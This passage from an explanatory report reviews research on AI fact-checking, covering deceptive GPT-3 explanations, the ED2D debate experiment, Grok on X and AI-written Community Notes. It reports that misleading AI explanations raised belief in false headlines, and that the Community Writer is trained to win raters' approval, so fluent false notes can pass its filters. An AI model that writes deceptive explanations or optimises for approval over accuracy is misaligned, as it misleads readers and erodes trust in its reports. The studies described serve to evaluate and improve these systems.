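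Readers believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the label didn't follow from the explanation, which is about as much as explanations had raised belief.

Danry and colleagues also report that misleading explanations changed ratings more than honest ones. Some of that difference may come from the scale, because a person who already rates a false headline at 2 can move only one point toward the correct rating but three points away from it.

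The study used the best of several explanations for each headline, so it tested GPT-3 at its most convincing. The results above cover only headlines, but an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also used trivia. One of its examples has the labels backwards. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

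### The ED2D experiment

Han and colleagues tested how the debates that ED2D publishes with its verdicts affect readers, using claims from Snopes25 and 200 native English speakers. One cohort of 100 people saw claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and another 100 saw claims that it had judged wrongly. Each cohort had four groups of 25:

- the control group saw only the claim;
- the ED2D group also saw the system's verdict, debate and evidence;
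- the Snopes group saw the claim with the article by Snopes's editors;
- the combined group saw both explanations.

Each participant judged ten true and ten false claims. The researchers warned participants that some explanations might be AI-generated and unreliable, and paid a bonus for accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

| Claims | Control | ED2D | Snopes | Combined |
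|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, ED2D right | 63.6 | 80.4 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| True, ED2D right | 67.4 | 81.2 | 88.8 | 92.4 |
| False, ED2D wrong | 59.6 | 42.0 | 81.2 | 68.0 |
| True, ED2D wrong | 68.8 | 52.0 | 82.8 | 75.6 |

When ED2D was right, it helped a lot. Han and colleagues describe it as comparable to the experts, which slightly overstates the result, since the Snopes articles did five to eight points better.

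When ED2D was wrong about false claims, people's accuracy fell from 59.6% to 42.0%, and they became more willing to share the claims. Showing the Snopes article beside the debate undid only part of the harm. People who saw both scored 68.0%, compared with 81.2% for those who read Snopes alone.

ED2D's debates were about equally persuasive whether its verdict was right or wrong. On false claims, 63.6% of the control group's judgments matched ED2D's verdict when it was right, and the debate raised this to 80.4%. When ED2D was wrong, 40.4% matched without the debate and 58.0% with it. Agreement rose by about 17 points in both cases, so the debate didn't help people tell ED2D's correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

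Its overall effect therefore depends on how often ED2D is right. It judged 203 of the 252 false claims in Snopes25 correctly and 49 wrongly. Weighting the two results by these numbers gives

$$\frac{203}{252} \times 80.4 + \frac{49}{252} \times 42.0 \approx 73$$

The same calculation gives about 63 for the control groups, so ED2D would raise accuracy on false claims by about ten points. For true claims the figures are about 74 and 68.

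These estimates are rough because they combine different people judging different claims, with only 25 people in each group. Each participant saw a system that was either always right or always wrong. In normal use, wrong verdicts are mixed with right ones, and a reader who has learned to trust the system may be easier to mislead than someone who sees 20 wrong verdicts in a row.

Even so, someone who copied ED2D's verdicts would be right about 81% of the false claims, compared with 73% for people who read the debates and decided for themselves. On the same weighting, the combined group would score about 84% on false claims and the Snopes group about 85%, so adding the debate seems to gain nothing when a professional fact-check exists. ED2D is more useful for claims that nobody has checked, but those claims have no Snopes article to limit the harm when ED2D is wrong.

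The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the debate itself, because no group saw ED2D's label alone. Danry's results suggest that both the label and the reasons contribute.

Three groups from the first cohort then judged ten new claims without help. The control group scored 66.9% and the ED2D group 75.9%, which Han and colleagues interpret as a lasting improvement in judgment. The paper gives 78.6% for the Snopes group, but that group's scores on true and false claims, 78.4% and 84.8%, average 81.6%. Some other figures also look wrong. With 25 people judging five claims of each kind, the scores on true and false claims should all be multiples of 0.8, and three of the six aren't. The cohort that saw wrong verdicts didn't take this test, so the results don't show whether debates that reach wrong verdicts also have a lasting effect.

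### Helping readers catch mistakes

Showing readers both sides of the argument did not stop ED2D's wrong verdicts from misleading them. One team always argues for the right answer, but readers may find the transcript too long to weigh carefully, or they may discount the side that the judges ruled against.

Quoting the evidence looks more promising. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that picked out the relevant parts of the evidence and described how they affected the system's verdict or its certainty. People who read them followed wrong advice no more often than people who got no explanation. In earlier studies, explanations that summarised the reasoning in general terms had led people to wrong conclusions.

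For the supplement claim, such an explanation might quote the ministry's web page, so a reader could notice the 2018 date even if the verifier had failed to account for it.

This is a modest result, because a method can avoid making people more gullible without helping them catch errors. The researchers also warn that cherry-picked quotations could be highly persuasive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that more powerful models may write misleading explanations that are more convincing, though readers can still check whether a quotation is out of context.

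Labelling a false headline "unsure" can make people more likely to believe it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) found this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, where they showed people 40 political headlines with fact-checks from ChatGPT, which labelled each one true, false or unsure. People may have reasoned that a false headline would have been easy to refute. A system that answers "not enough evidence" should therefore explain what it looked for and failed to find.

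Telling readers that AI was involved probably won't protect them from wrong verdicts either. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still improved people's ability to tell true from false when they knew about the AI. That helps when the fact-check is accurate, but the people whom ED2D misled had also received a warning about AI.

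### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Millions of people have encountered AI fact-checking outside experiments. On the social network X, anyone can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Thomas Renault and colleagues counted about 1.6 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

Speed is a large part of the appeal of asking Grok to fact-check posts on X. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied requests from January and February 2026 and found that Grok typically answered in about a minute. X also has Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate, but only 3.3% of the posts in the study displayed one. The median note appeared more than seven hours after the first request to Grok.

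To measure accuracy, Renault's team compared the chatbots with professional fact-checkers. An early version of the study, *@Grok Is This True?*, used 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals on 54.5% and Perplexity on 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with each other on 64.0%. A later version, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% between fact-checkers. Grok thus came close to the professionals' level of agreement, but that level is low. These posts seem much harder to label than a typical benchmark claim.

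The two chatbots often disagreed as well. When both rated the same post, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time and opposite ratings 13.6% of the time. Wack and Warren found more agreement when they asked Perplexity about posts that Grok had called clearly true or false. Excluding posts it couldn't resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones.

Fact-checkers at the Indian news site The Quint found that the chatbots on X gave differing responses to the same or similar questions. This is closer to logical inconsistency than disagreement between two models is, since two models can disagree without either contradicting itself. Users are unlikely to notice the differing responses, because most ask only once.

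Grok's verdict can also conflict with a Community Note without either being wrong. In 37% of cases where Grok rated a post true but a displayed note called it misleading, the note criticized the framing, missing context, outdated information or a minor detail, and did not dispute the main claim. Similarly, Grok could rate the supplement claim true when it is worded with "and" instead of "so", while a note points out the 2018 date.

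Readers usually can't see what Grok's verdict is based on. Wack and Warren found that only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% offered no evidence. Grok may have read good sources without naming them, so this doesn't prove that its verification was superficial. But readers don't get the evidence that might help them catch a mistake.

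In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reported in *@Grok Is This True?*, chatbot fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants were told which chatbot had written the fact-check, their reactions to Grok split along party lines, but their reactions to Perplexity didn't.

### Depending on other people's fact-checks

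Chatbots do better when a professional has already checked the claim. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) gives an example from the US and Israeli attack on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. A missile struck a girls' school in Minab, and posts on X falsely claimed that footage of it came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service, traced key footage to the school, and the chatbot Grok repeatedly cited its findings. By April 8, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages. At other times, Grok failed to recognise manipulated images.

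This is a good use of a chatbot, but it is closer to finding a fact-check than to making one. It works only if the chatbot can access the article. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did. Organisations can add ClaimReview, a standard set of labels that lets software identify the claim and the verdict in an article.

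Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a test in which 15 models assigned one of PolitiFact's six ratings to each of more than 6,000 claims. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's fact-checks were online. Giving the models PolitiFact's summaries more than tripled their average macro-F1. Those summaries probably reveal much of the answer, so the gain mostly shows that the models can use a finished fact-check.

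Fact-checkers have not yet finished checking breaking news, and Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, advises against trusting Grok on fast-moving stories and images of conflict. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News points out that Grok also draws on posts from X, so it may count repeated posts of a false claim as evidence that the claim is true.

Other chatbots also make mistakes with current claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims in the news, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. These errors could come from outdated training data, bad search results or misreadings of good ones. The test used only false claims, so a chatbot that rejected every claim would have scored perfectly.

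### AI-written Community Notes

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write Community Notes, but a note still becomes public only if human users who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. In November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* reported that eight AI writers produced 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. By June 2026, a single system from X's own team, the Community Writer, produced 52%, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

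Li and Bakker (2026) found in an independent field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, that raters liked AI notes. They ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. A smaller share of the AI notes became public (13% compared with 18%), but most were posted later and so received fewer ratings.

To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker analysed individual ratings, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters, as estimated from their model. The evidence that AI notes did better across the political spectrum therefore comes mostly from neutral and left-leaning raters. The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

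Both studies measure whether raters approve of a note, not whether it is accurate. Raters can look up a note's sources, but they can also believe a fluent mistake, as the readers of ED2D's debates did. The Community Writer increases this risk because its developers trained it to write notes that people will find helpful. One of its filters predicts whether raters will approve a draft, and another program deletes notes that get poor early ratings, so a false note that raters like would pass both.

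Raters do catch some errors. For example, they kept a draft from appearing in which an AI described an event in September 2025 as coming "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", although he was then serving his second term. The draft cited ABC News, but the mistake looks like superficial verification, in which the model relied on outdated memory instead of what any recent article would have shown.

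In October 2025, an AI-drafted note wrongly claimed that a new MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. The note never won approval, but screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the false claim in a post that he later deleted. CJR doesn't establish whether the AI writer had matched the video to the wrong footage or guessed from its appearance. The Community Writer now has a filter that compares screenshots and requires an exact match before a note can claim that footage is old.
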